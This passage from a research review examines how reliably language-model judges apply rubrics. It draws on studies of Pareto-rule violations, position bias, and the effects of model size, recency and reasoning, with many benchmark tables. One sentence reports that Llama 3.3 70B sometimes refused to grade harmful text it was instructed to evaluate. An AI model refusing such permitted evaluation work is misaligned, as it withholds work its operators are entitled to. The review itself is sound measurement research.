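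A judge can follow the rubric and still have low adherence, because the 2025 prompt tells it to decide how much each criterion should count "for this particular task and knowledge domain". Suppose half the questions are maths and half are poems, and a judge bases its overall judgement entirely on correctness for the maths and entirely on style for the poems. If its scores for correctness and style are unrelated and vary equally, the best single set of weights is one half for each, and R² is 0.50. The judge did what the prompt asked, but half of its variance counts as unexplained. Feuer and colleagues define a check that fits separate weights to different groups of questions, but the adherence score doesn't use it.

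Unreadable output may also have affected the lowest scores. When the scoring program couldn't extract a judgment, it recorded "no preference". This happened in under 0.1% of cases for GPT-4o-mini but in 8% to 40% for DeepSeek-R1-32B, depending on the setting. If the program missed a criterion score but captured the overall verdict, adherence would fall for reasons unrelated to how the judge weighed the criteria. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) later used the square root of the unexplained share to measure bias. They attribute its generally high values more to benchmark design than to any particular judge.

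### A rule against weighing

Researchers can test how a judge combines criterion scores by giving it the scores. Pan and colleagues did this in TradeoffBench, which also gives the judge a complete rule for combining them, so any departure from that rule is an error.

The questions are simple: additions, number comparisons, odd-or-even questions, sequences and unit conversions. The five criteria are a correct answer, two required supporting facts, a set format, a word limit and a required word. A program can check all five. Judges must apply the strict Pareto rule:

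- An answer wins if it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none.
- If the answers are equal on every criterion, the verdict is "equal".
- If each answer is better on something, the verdict is "underdetermined".

The prompt also forbids the judge to infer weights or priorities or to go by the majority of criteria.

In one test item, the question is whether 66 or 11 is larger. Both answers give 66, use the right format and include the required word. Answer A includes both supporting facts, but filler puts it over the nine-word limit. Answer B is within the limit but omits one of the facts. The rubric doesn't rank completeness against concision, so the only permitted verdict is "underdetermined".

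Of the benchmark's 4,200 pairs, 2,566 have a clear winner, 289 are equal and 1,345 are split. In the main test, judges saw which answer won each criterion, but not the answers or the criteria's names. Six open-weight judges, none using a reasoning mode, got every clear and equal pair right, but on the split pairs all six sometimes named a winner that the rule doesn't allow. Pan and colleagues then reran the test with A and B swapped.

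| Judge | Unsupported winners, original order | Same answer picked in both orders | First position picked in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 119 (8.85%) | 0 | 0 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 140 (10.41%) | 102 | 0 |
| OLMo Hybrid 7B | 237 (17.62%) | 62 | 11 |
| Phi-4 14B | 301 (22.38%) | 165 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 345 (25.65%) | 72 | 78 |
| GLM-4 9B | 1,091 (81.12%) | 176 | 766 |

Much of GLM-4's high rate is position bias. On 766 pairs, it picked the first answer in both orders. Mistral never picked the same answer in both orders. It named a winner only when the answer with more criteria in its favour came first.

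In all 577 cases where a judge picked the same answer in both orders, that answer had won more criteria, so these picks follow the majority rule that the prompt forbids. On the 518 split pairs where each answer won the same number of criteria, no judge picked the same answer in both orders. The consistent picks account for only about a quarter of the 2,233 unsupported winners that the six judges named in the original order. Many of the others depended on which answer came first.

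A judge that goes by the majority gives every criterion the same weight, which Feuer and colleagues expected of judges in 2024 but did not find. The two results are compatible because TradeoffBench's lists don't name the criteria, so a judge can't favour style over correctness even if it normally would. The test shows whether a judge obeys the ban on weighing, but little about which qualities it values.

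The judges also compared 849 of the split pairs without the rule. The prompt gave them the rubric and both answers, asked which was better overall, and allowed a tie. They named a winner on 96.6% to 100% of the pairs. Adding the rule to the same texts reduced this to between 36% and 71% for five judges, but only to 99.4% for GLM-4. Accuracy on the clear pairs also fell, from 95–99% to 52–75%, so the rule may simply have made judges answer "tie" more often, rather than getting them to partly follow it. Poor reading can't fully explain the errors on clear pairs, since the same judges usually found the better answer in the same texts when asked only which was better. They struggled when they had to make five separate comparisons and apply the rule in one step.

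### With reasoning, and without the rule

Reasoning almost eliminated the violations when judges received the criterion scores. Each of the five criteria can favour A, favour B or rate them equal, so there are 3⁵ = 243 possible lists, of which 180 are split. Pan and colleagues tested three judges on every list, in both orders, with three random seeds and three ways of writing the list. This produced 9,720 judgments on split lists with reasoning and 9,720 without. The table gives the share of split lists on which judges named a winner.

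| Judge | No reasoning, words | No reasoning, signed numbers | No reasoning, table | Reasoning, all formats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 79.0% | 28.3% | 7.8% | 1 of 3,240 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 26.9% | 37.7% | 3.1% | 1 of 3,240 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 5.8% | 3.4% | 0.0% | 0 of 3,240 |

Without reasoning, the three judges broke the rule in 2,075 judgments (21%), compared with two when they used reasoning. In those two, Qwen3 8B missed a criterion that favoured B, and EXAONE identified a four-to-one split but still named the majority's choice. The judges with reasoning also got all 3,402 clear and equal cases right, so they weren't following the rule simply by never picking a winner.

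The experiment doesn't establish which part of the reasoning mode helps. Without it, no reply was longer than 17 tokens, which is too short to go through the list. Putting the same information in a table also cut Qwen3 8B's violations from 79.0% to 7.8% without any reasoning.

The evidence on size is weaker. Qwen3.8 27B broke the rule far less often than Qwen3 8B, but it is also a newer model. In the earlier test, the two largest judges had the lowest rates, but they come from different developers, and the 7B OLMo did better than the 14B Phi-4.

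Violations reappeared among reasoning judges when they had to read the answers themselves. On 200 split pairs, each judged in both orders, Qwen3 8B picked a winner in 84 of 400 judgments, Qwen3.8 27B in 31, and GPT-6.1 Sol in none.

Pan and colleagues then removed the rule for GPT-6.1 Sol and asked it to compare the answers on each criterion and give an overall assessment, with "underdetermined" still an option. The model named a winner in 176 of 400 judgments, even though its own criterion scores were split every time. The instructions and the output format changed together, so the missing rule may not account for the whole difference. The 176 verdicts are gap-filling, since nothing in this prompt forbade weighing the criteria.

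How often GPT-6.1 Sol filled the gap depended on how lopsided the split was:

| Criteria won by each answer | Judgments | Winner named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 148 | 5% |
| 2 and 2 | 24 | 8% |
| 2 and 1 | 156 | 66% |
| 3 and 2 | 6 | 83% |
| 3 and 1 | 42 | 83% |
| 4 and 1 | 24 | 96% |

When GPT-6.1 Sol named a winner, it always chose the answer that had won more criteria, if there was one. The older open-weight judges did the same in their stable picks. Pan and colleagues don't report how often the correct answer lost, which would show whether the judge gives correctness the same weight as including a required word.

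In 119 of the 176 verdicts, GPT-6.1 Sol gave no reason for letting some criteria outweigh others, which Pan and colleagues call "silent value completion". Someone reading those verdicts could not tell that the rubric had left the weights open. The model gave a reason in another 52, most often that one answer met more criteria, and the remaining five were ambiguous.

### Splits in human labels

The last test uses real conversations from MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. On 23 of the pairs tested, all four people agreed on which answer each criterion favoured, and different criteria favoured different answers. Four judge models, all using reasoning, read these pairs in both orders, scored the three criteria themselves, and gave a verdict under the strict Pareto rule.

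| Judge | Valid judgments | Winner named | Judge's own scores split | Verdicts that broke the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 45 | 16 | 29 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46 | 25 | 21 | 0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 46 | 35 | 10 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 29 | 25 | 4 | 0 |

By the human labels, every one of these pairs should have been "underdetermined", but Qwen3.8 27B named a winner in 35 of 46 judgments and Qwen3 8B in 25. Both models applied the rule correctly to their own scores every time, so the higher count doesn't show that the larger and newer model was worse at following the rule. It named more winners because it less often scored one answer better on one criterion and the other answer better on another. For example, suppose people find answer A more helpful and answer B less harmful. A judge that agrees about helpfulness but sees no difference in harm must name A the winner, because by its own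 scores A is better on one criterion and worse on none.

A larger test of 700 MultiPref pairs supports this reading. Qwen3 8B reported a split in 196 judgments and broke the rule in seven of them. Qwen3.8 27B reported a split in 146 judgments and never broke the rule.

The absence of rule-breaking could have the same flaw as high schematic adherence, because a judge might pick a winner first and then report "same" on any criterion that conflicted with that choice. If so, judges should report fewer splits under the rule, since a split now prevents them from naming a winner. On the same 73 pairs, GPT-6.1 Sol reported 37 splits without the rule and 38 with it. Qwen3.8 27B was not compared in this way, but in a separate test its agreement with people's criterion scores was almost the same whether it also had to give a verdict (50.7%) or not (50.5%). Neither result suggests that these judges adjusted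 their scores to fit a verdict.

GPT-6.1 Sol supplied the missing weights much more often on these more natural criteria than on TradeoffBench's sums and number comparisons. Without the rule, it named a winner in 36 of the 37 judgments where its own scores were split, and it stated its reason in 29 of them. With the rule, it named a winner in none of the 38 such judgments.

People also choose their own weights when the rubric leaves them open, and they don't always choose the same ones. On seven of the 23 pairs, human raters who agreed on which option each criterion favored chose opposite winners overall. Raters also often score the criteria differently. Pan and colleagues applied the strict Pareto rule to individual raters' own scores and found that the winner contradicted the same rater's overall choice in only 0.6% of 2,707 cases. When they used the average scores of the other three raters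 instead, the figure rose to 28.8%. A judge can therefore apply a rubric perfectly and still disagree with a particular person because the two score the criteria differently.

### Setting the weights in advance

A rubric's author can narrow the gap without choosing exact weights. Pan and colleagues tried this on HUMAINE, a dataset of human comparisons with four criteria and an overall winner. They allowed each criterion any weight from 0.20 to 0.40, with the four adding up to 1. If three criteria favour A and the fourth, with weight w, favours B, then

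A's lead = (1 − w) − w = 1 − 2w.

Since w is at most 0.40, A leads by at least 0.20 and wins under every permitted weighting. A rubric author who wanted to protect safety could raise the limit on its weight to 0.55. If safety were the only criterion against A, the lead could then fall to −0.10, and the rubric would no longer determine a winner.

With weights between 0.20 and 0.40, 80.5% of 30,425 comparisons could be decided, up from 78.0% under the strict Pareto rule. The extra decisions were less reliable. Where people had named an overall winner, 3.9% of the extra decisions contradicted that choice, compared with 0.9% of the decisions the strict rule could already make.

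These calculations used no judge model. A program can combine any supplied scores, including a judge's. On the 700 MultiPref pairs, combining the judges' scores this way corrected Qwen3 8B's seven violations and left every other valid verdict from the two Qwen judges unchanged, including those based on scores that people disagreed with.

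## Larger, newer and reasoning judges

Someone choosing a judge model to apply a rubric may assume that the most capable model is the safest choice. The argument for this is simple:

1. Larger and newer models follow instructions better.
2. Applying a supplied criterion is following an instruction.
3. So larger and newer models apply supplied criteria better.

Most published comparisons can't separate the effects of a judge's size, recency and reasoning ability, because a new flagship model is usually larger and newer than its rivals and able to reason. The useful comparisons hold two of these roughly fixed by comparing a large and a small model from one generation, successive releases at the same tier, or one model with its reasoning switched on and off.

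### The premises

*ComplexIF* (2026), which tests how well models obey many constraints over a multi-turn conversation, gives some support for the first premise. On constraints that a program can't check, Claude Opus 4.6 scores 76.5 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 71.5. Sonnet 4.6 is only 1.8 points ahead of its predecessor, Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash is newer than Gemini 3.1 Pro but belongs to a smaller tier, and it scores slightly lower (70.9 compared with 72.9).

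These scores also come from judge models applying written criteria. Three judges scored the same responses, and the average over 14 models was 68.1 with Opus 4.6 as the judge and 61.2 with GPT-5.5. Each comparison above goes in the same direction with all three judges, so the order of the models is more trustworthy than the scores.

The second premise is true, but applying a criterion takes more than following most instructions. The judge has to interpret the criterion correctly, compare the answers on it, and give the verdict it requires. In a conflict pair, that means endorsing an answer it would otherwise have rated lower, something a model told to write fewer than fifty words rarely has to do.

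Greater capability could even make it harder for a judge to follow supplied criteria. For example, a strong model told to prefer the shorter answer might reject it for wrongly dating the fall of the Berlin Wall to 1988. A weak model is less likely to do so because it may not detect the error.

Average scores wouldn't reveal such a problem. In an invented example, 20 of 100 pairs are conflict pairs. An older judge gets 64 of the 80 agreeing pairs and 12 of the conflict pairs right, while a newer one gets 79 and 8 right. Overall accuracy rises from 76% to 87%, but the default-following rate on conflict pairs also rises, from 40% to 60%. The conclusion therefore needs evidence other than average scores.

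### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

In June 2026, Norman and colleagues published the broadest comparison of judges by size and date. They tested 21 models from nine providers on 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, the 350 pairs of JudgeBench, and 2,981 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer in each pair is marked as better. The 118 runs, done at temperature 0 in March and April 2026, produced about 541,000 judgments.

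Every judge gave one verdict per pair on all three benchmarks, and Cohen's kappa measures how well its verdicts agree with the labels. The judges also compared the MT-Bench answers in both orders. Position bias is how far the share of verdicts that favored the answer shown first is from 50%. For 17 of the judges, Norman and colleagues repeated MT-Bench and JudgeBench three to five times in both orders and counted how often swapping the answers changed the verdict.

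| Judge | Released | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa | Position bias | Changed by swap, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | Apr 2024 | 0.392 | 0.271 | 0.679 | 0.058 | – |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.451 | 0.309 | 0.745 | 0.045 | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 0.396 | 0.325 | 0.622 | 0.047 | 38.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Dec 2024 | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 | 0.057 | 25.3% |
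| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Mar 2025 | 0.447 | 0.603 | 0.830 | 0.002 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | Apr 2025 | 0.451 | 0.487 | 0.809 | 0.053 | 18.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Apr 2025 | 0.432 | 0.466 | 0.795 | 0.050 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Apr 2025 | 0.437 | 0.578 | 0.817 | 0.125 | 21.9% |
| Qwen 3 8B | Apr 2025 | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 | 0.192 | 36.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 0.440 | 0.633 | 0.886 | 0.008 | 14.6% |
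| gpt-oss-120B | Aug 2025 | 0.441 | 0.687 | 0.880 | 0.037 | 11.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 0.435 | 0.653 | 0.873 | 0.041 | 16.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Dec 2025 | 0.486 | 0.545 | 0.826 | 0.094 | 18.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | 0.461 | 0.720 | 0.873 | 0.004 | 12.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 | 0.004 | 2.2% |
| GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | 0.442 | 0.596 | 0.838 | 0.052 | 22.7% |
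| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Feb 2026 | 0.484 | 0.782 | 0.871 | 0.015 | 8.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Feb 2026 | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 | 0.038 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Mar 2026 | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 | 0.083 | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 0.376 | 0.372 | 0.798 | 0.013 | 19.6% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | Mar 2026 | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 | 0.020 | 15.6% |

All the judges used one pairwise prompt, so the table measures how accurate they are and how steady, not whether they would follow a different criterion. The ranking also depends heavily on the benchmark. Only Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reach the top three on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench, and Llama 3.3 70B falls from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench. (The paper, a preprint, describes this largest shift as 14 places in its abstract and 15 in its results. Its table of ranks supports 15.)

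### Newer judges

Newer judges are much better at picking the correct answer, but they agree with people only slightly more about which answer is better. On JudgeBench, kappa averages 0.30 for the four judges released in 2024, 0.55 for the nine from 2025 and 0.69 for the eight from 2026. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, the averages for the same groups are 0.43, 0.44 and 0.46.

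OpenAI's main models show the same contrast. From GPT-4o to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, kappa on JudgeBench rises from 0.309 to 0.487 to 0.606, while on MT-Bench it barely changes (0.451, 0.451 and 0.457). Part of the first rise comes from a low starting point, because JudgeBench's pairs are especially hard for GPT-4o, which wrote the answers. Some of the questions may also have been in the later models' training data, because the benchmark has been public since 2024.

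Over the same three releases, position bias rose from 0.045 to 0.053 to 0.083. GPT-5.4 was more sensitive to answer order than GPT-4.1 on MT-Bench, where swapping the answers changed 11.4% of its verdicts, compared with 7.8% for GPT-4.1. But it was less sensitive on the harder JudgeBench, where swapping changed 10.5% of its verdicts, compared with 18.1% for GPT-4.1.

The position-bias figures also don't fit the swap figures. If a judge always names a winner, a pair on which the same answer wins in both orders gives each position one win. Only a verdict that changes with the order can move the first position's share away from 50%, so

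share of verdicts changed by the swap ≥ 2 × position bias.

By this limit, swapping the answers should have changed at least 16.6% of GPT-5.4's MT-Bench verdicts, but it changed only 11.4%. Nine of the 17 judges fall below the limit. One possible cause is ties, which MT-Bench allows. A tie gives neither position a win, so a judge that often declares ties would seem to have a position bias even if it had none. The 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B is therefore doubtful too, although swapping the answers changed more than a third of its JudgeBench verdicts.

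The smaller OpenAI models don't improve steadily. On JudgeBench, kappa rises from 0.325 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.466 for GPT-4.1-mini, then falls to 0.372 for GPT-5.4-mini, which also ranks last of 21 judges on MT-Bench. Anthropic's Sonnet models show clearer improvement. Between Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.6, kappa on JudgeBench rises from 0.633 to 0.782, and the share of verdicts that change with the order of the answers falls from 14.6% to 8.5%.

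### Larger judges

Providers rarely publish the sizes of closed models, so this comparison uses model tiers instead. Higher tiers usually do better on JudgeBench, but the gap varies. Opus 4.6 is 0.093 ahead of Sonnet 4.6, and GPT-5.4 is 0.234 ahead of its mini version. GPT-4.1 leads GPT-4.1-mini by only 0.021, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Flash by 0.025, and GPT-4o is slightly behind GPT-4o-mini.

Position bias does not consistently fall as models get larger. Gemini 2.5 Pro has almost none (0.002), compared with 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-5.4 has more than GPT-5.4 mini (0.083 against 0.013). The mini's verdicts were still less consistent on MT-Bench, where swapping the order of the answers changed 13.7% of them, against 11.4% for the full model. The mini's changes seem to favour both positions about equally, so they cancel out in the average.

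The two Gemini judges also differ in more than size. Norman and colleagues suppressed reasoning to keep the judges comparable, but their settings allowed Gemini 2.5 Pro 128 reasoning tokens and Flash none. They recorded no suppression for gpt-oss-120B or MiniMax M2.7, both of which scored higher on JudgeBench than GPT-5.4 did with reasoning off. Some of the differences attributed to size or provider may therefore come from reasoning.

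None of these comparisons varies the criteria. Kim and colleagues came closest to testing size with a changed rubric when they reversed the rating scale. They found larger deficits for Qwen3.5 122B than for the 27B model on four of five benchmarks, though the differences were small.

A study from March 2026 varies how much guidance the judge receives. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, started with 37 models and five types of prompt. The judges had to decide, for example, whether an answer encouraged harm, could damage a brand or was factually correct, and reply with one of two labels. One person had labelled the 534 items. The measure is the F1 score,

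F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of answers the judge flagged that deserved it, and recall is the share of deserving answers that it flagged.

The study tested 12 models on the full data, after dropping others that produced unreadable output, were too slow or scored poorly. It used three prompts: a basic one, one with detailed criteria, and one that asks for step-by-step reasoning. The open models with at least 32 billion parameters did best with the more complex prompts, especially the step-by-step one. So did GPT-4o, which had the highest score (0.96). Most smaller models did better with the basic prompt or the detailed criteria, though Qwen2.5 14B gained from step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Pro did not.

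This fits Thakur and colleagues' finding that long guidelines helped strong judges a little and hurt weak ones. It shares a weakness with their test, because all three prompts describe the same category of content. The prompt that helped large models most also adds reasoning.

With the longer prompts, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5 14B and Mistral NeMo 12B sometimes called two statements "somewhat similar", although the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not similar". Llama 3.3 70B, the largest open model in the study, sometimes refused to grade harmful text at all. In those cases, a default from training overrode the instruction despite the model's size.

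Small judges were at least as repeatable as large ones. Over five runs at temperature 0, every judge repeated at least 95.5% of its verdicts, and Gemma 2 9B was more consistent than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B. Qwen 3 8B likewise had the highest test-retest reliability in the 21-judge study. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites earlier work in which two small local judges gave highly repeatable scores that correlated only weakly with human scores. High repeatability makes default-following easier to measure, but it doesn't show that a judge follows criteria.

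Biskupski and Kleber also tested Prometheus 2, a 7B model that its developers trained to score answers against custom criteria. It did worse than the general-purpose Qwen2.5 7B with the basic prompt on every dataset except the one about personal information. They suspect that this was because it had to give a two-way verdict, which it hadn't been trained to do, or because it lacked the reference answers it relies on. A model described as able to follow any criterion may therefore follow criteria only in a familiar format. The result doesn't show that training for criteria fails, and RewardAnything, the 8B model that Yu and colleagues trained on principles, suggests that such training can work.

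### Small and large juries

Disagreement among judges applying the same criterion to the same answer limits how faithfully they can all be following it. *AsymmetryZero* (Looram, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) compared this disagreement in two juries of five open-weight models each. The "frontier" jury had DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5, gpt-oss-120B, Llama 3.3 70B and Kimi K2.5. The "compact" jury had models of 4 to 8 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and Ministral series.

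Four AI agents attempted 75 tasks, mostly in science and mathematics, for which experts had written the criteria. Each judge marked each criterion as met or not met, and the majority decided, giving 429 decisions per jury. The two juries agreed on 83.7% of criteria, averaged over the four agents, with a range from 75.9% to 89.6%.

The compact judges disagreed among themselves far more often:

| Vote within the jury | Frontier | Compact |
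|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 73.3% | 36.9% |
| 4–1 | 17.8% | 32.4% |
| 3–2 | 8.9% | 30.7% |

Five judges make ten pairs. Four of those pairs disagree in a 4–1 vote, and six disagree in a 3–2 vote. Two judges picked at random from the frontier jury therefore disagree about 0.4 × 17.8% + 0.6 × 8.9% = 12.5% of the time. For the compact jury, the same calculation gives 31.4%.

In one task, the agent had to evaluate the third cohomology group. The criterion required an argument that a particular expression, Y, was a 3-cocycle, but the agent gave only the general definition. All five frontier judges failed the answer. The compact jury also failed it, but by three votes to two, because Gemma 3 4B and OLMo 3 7B gave credit for the definition. Those two judges applied the criterion too loosely by accepting something close to what it required. But GLM-5's explanation also listed the agent's use of the wrong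 Greek letter as a fault, which is a weak reason to fail a proof.

Looram and colleagues had no human labels to check which jury was right, and agreement among judges doesn't show that they are correct. If all five frontier judges ignored a criterion and preferred the same answers by default, they would still vote 5–0 every time. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* points to shared training signals as one possible cause of such shared errors.

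The comparison also mixes the effects of size, release date and reasoning. The frontier jury wrote about 23,000 tokens per criterion and the compact jury about 5,800, so the frontier judges probably reasoned at much greater length. Not every frontier judge is stronger than every compact one. On JudgeBench, Llama 3.3 70B from the frontier jury has a kappa of 0.283, and Qwen 3 8B from the compact jury has a kappa of 0.289.

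The small judges may be good enough for a developer who only wants a total score, such as for a leaderboard. Both juries gave the same score on 70% to 87% of tasks, depending on the agent, and the compact jury cost about 97% less. But many disagreements over separate criteria disappeared when the scores were added up, so agreement on the total doesn't show that the small judges are reliable on any particular criterion.

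### The same criteria under seven judges

An experiment published in October 2026 changed only the judge and kept the criteria and prompts fixed. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how much of people's taste can be captured by written criteria. They collected real decisions, such as which answer won a bounty on the programming site Stack Overflow, and had a judge score each text on a long list of criteria. A separate model then learned to predict the decision from those scores.

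The result is an AUC, the probability that a text people chose gets a higher predicted score than one they didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the AUC from each judge's criterion scores alone.

| Judge | Maths bounties | Stack Overflow bounties | Story upvotes | Joke upvotes | Agency replies to public comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.696 | 0.753 | 0.648 | 0.748 | 0.672 |
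| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.686 | 0.745 | – | – | – |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.680 | 0.736 | 0.632 | 0.687 | 0.631 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.672 | 0.726 | 0.634 | 0.671 | 0.644 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.678 | 0.738 | – | – | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.659 | 0.722 | 0.560 | 0.662 | 0.669 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.592 | – | – |

More capable judges generally do a little better. Within the Llama 3.1 series, going from 8B to 70B adds 0.027 on maths bounties and 0.023 on Stack Overflow. The best judge overall, Gemma 4 31B, is newer than the 70B Llama but less than half its size. On public comments, however, the 8B Llama beats both 14B models and nearly matches Gemma 4. The gap on jokes may be exaggerated, because the researchers used Gemma 4 while searching for the joke criteria.

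Letting judges choose their own prompt barely helped. Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B each chose the most suitable of five scoring templates, but this changed the AUC of the full prediction, which also used program-computed features, by at most 0.003.

These figures measure whether a judge's scores help predict what people chose, not whether the judge followed the criteria. The prediction model learns how to use each score, so if a judge applied a criterion backwards every time, the model would learn to reverse those scores and the AUC would be no lower.

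Scores on single criteria show more directly whether judges apply the same standard. Spangher and colleagues compared how each judge and Gemma 4 ranked the same texts on the same criterion. The median rank correlation ranged from 0.16 to 0.45 on maths and from 0.18 to 0.59 on Stack Overflow, with higher values for more capable judges. So judges whose scores predict people's choices about equally well can still disagree widely about which texts meet a given criterion. When a judge's ranking correlates weakly with Gemma 4's, at least one of them is misapplying the criterion, and it may be Gemma 4.

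### Reasoning on and off

The sweep left out reasoning models because its scoring method reads a single token. Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off largely separates the effect of reasoning from the effects of size and release date. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison with three small Qwen3 models, of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

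The study used the four parts of RewardBench and showed every pair of answers in both orders. The bare prompt contained only the user's request and the two answers, so its results are the models' default verdicts. Other prompts added a rubric written for each part of the benchmark, a reference answer or worked examples. The table compares the bare prompt, the bare prompt with reasoning, and the prompt with the rubric.

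| Judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, bare prompt | 64.0% | 44.5% | 47.8% | 51.5% |
| 0.6B, rubric | 71.0% | 44.7% | 44.0% | 51.7% |
| 0.6B, reasoning | 83.0% | 46.6% | 48.1% | 70.3% |
| 1.7B, bare prompt | 86.5% | 46.6% | 71.6% | 65.8% |
| 1.7B, rubric | 87.3% | 49.7% | 84.5% | 63.4% |
| 1.7B, reasoning | 93.0% | 60.1% | 71.7% | 86.9% |
| 4B, bare prompt | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% |
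| 4B, rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% |
| 4B, reasoning | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% |

Reasoning adds about ten points on average at each of the three sizes. With it, the 1.7B model averages 77.9%, close to the 4B model without it (79.1%). Reasoning improved the 4B model by 10.5 points with less than twice the computation, while seven worked examples improved it by 4.5 points with about eight times as much. But reasoning isn't enough when a model is too small. Even with it, the 0.6B judge stays below 50% on hard chat and safety.

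On safety, the rubric works better than reasoning for the two larger models. Reasoning slightly improved the default verdicts. The rubric changed the standard by defining a proper refusal and penalising both hedging and refusals of harmless requests. Jayarao and colleagues attribute its success to safety being a matter of policy, so judging it depends more on having the rules than on reasoning.

The study's default verdicts also allow a rough estimate of default-following. If the benchmark's safety labels match what the rubric requires, the 4B model's conflict pairs are the 15.8% of pairs it got wrong with the bare prompt. With the rubric, it got 4.7% of all pairs wrong. Even if all those errors fell on conflict pairs, its default-following rate would be 4.7 ÷ 15.8, or about 29%. The same calculation gives at most 55% for the 1.7B model. It gives no limit below 100% for the 0.6B model, because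 the rubric made that model's verdicts worse.

These figures are upper limits, so a judge with a lower limit doesn't necessarily have a lower rate. The calculation also ignores noise, and the rubrics may have fitted the labels unusually well because the researchers wrote one for each part of the benchmark. Still, the two larger judges clearly followed the rubric over many of their defaults, and the smallest shows no sign of doing so. This is some of the best evidence for the argument from capability, but it covers only very small models, so it can't show whether the improvement continues among models a hundred times larger.

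The published results don't include a judge that had both the rubric and reasoning, the combination most relevant here. In the closest result, from Pan and colleagues, reasoning judges almost never broke a strict rule when they saw only the criterion scores and not the answers, so they had no answers to prefer.

Reasoning also made the 4B judge more resistant to irrelevant cues. The share of verdicts that stayed the same rose from 83.4% to 91.3% when the answers swapped places, from 86.6% to 91.8% when the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one answer, and from 73.9% to 83.5% when answers were padded. However, Jayarao and colleagues didn't correct for verdicts that would have changed without any cue, and both modes used settings that let the output vary at random, so reasoning may have made the judge less erratic rather than less biased.

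The 21-judge study doesn't contradict this. Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built for reasoning would all have a position bias below 0.05, but only Gemini 3.1 Pro did. The other two, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, ran with reasoning off, while Gemini had 128 tokens for reasoning. The failed prediction shows that training a model to reason doesn't remove position bias when the model isn't allowed to reason, but it doesn't test what happens when the model is allowed to.

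### The newest judges

The models in that study date from March 2026 or earlier. Lukassen et al. and Pan et al. tested several later models, but neither group measured how often those models give their default verdict when a criterion requires the other one.

Other recent comparisons measure agreement with people, and they suggest that the newest or largest judge won't always be the best. *CultureConverse* (August 2026) compared 11 judges with human ratings of conversations about East and Southeast Asian cultures. GPT-5 mini, a small model from 2025, did best. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had a larger average error than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.889 against 0.837), and it also scored the conversations further below the human ratings than Gemini 3 Flash did.

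*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro to rate legal reasoning about human rights cases. All three matched people's yes/no labels 96% to 98% of the time. When they rated quality on a scale, GPT-5.5 came closest to the human ratings, with a rank correlation of only 0.33. New models can evidently agree with people on a clear question and still grade by a different standard when the question is vague.

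A judge's rank on JudgeBench is also a poor guide to its rank on work with detailed rubrics. Gemini 3.1 Pro is far ahead of GPT-5.4 on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.841 against 0.606, but the two are nearly level on the expert rubrics of *Legal Research Bench* (2026), at 0.726 and 0.715. *Legal Research Bench* uses GPT-5.4 as its judge because that model's mistakes were more balanced. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 1.3 items for each one it wrongly passed, while the Gemini and Claude judges wrongly failed more than three. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when not to act, GPT-5.4 matched the human majority on 97.1% of 277 responses, GLM-5 on 94.2% and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 87.7%, although Haiku ranks above both on JudgeBench. Different reasoning settings may explain some of these reversals.

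Sometimes the wording of the prompt matters as much as the choice of model. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) tests judges on 35 combinations of language and criterion. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best judge on 12 of them, and eight other models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, were best on the other 23. The paper also compares three versions of the prompt, and the same judge came first under all three in only four of the 35 combinations.

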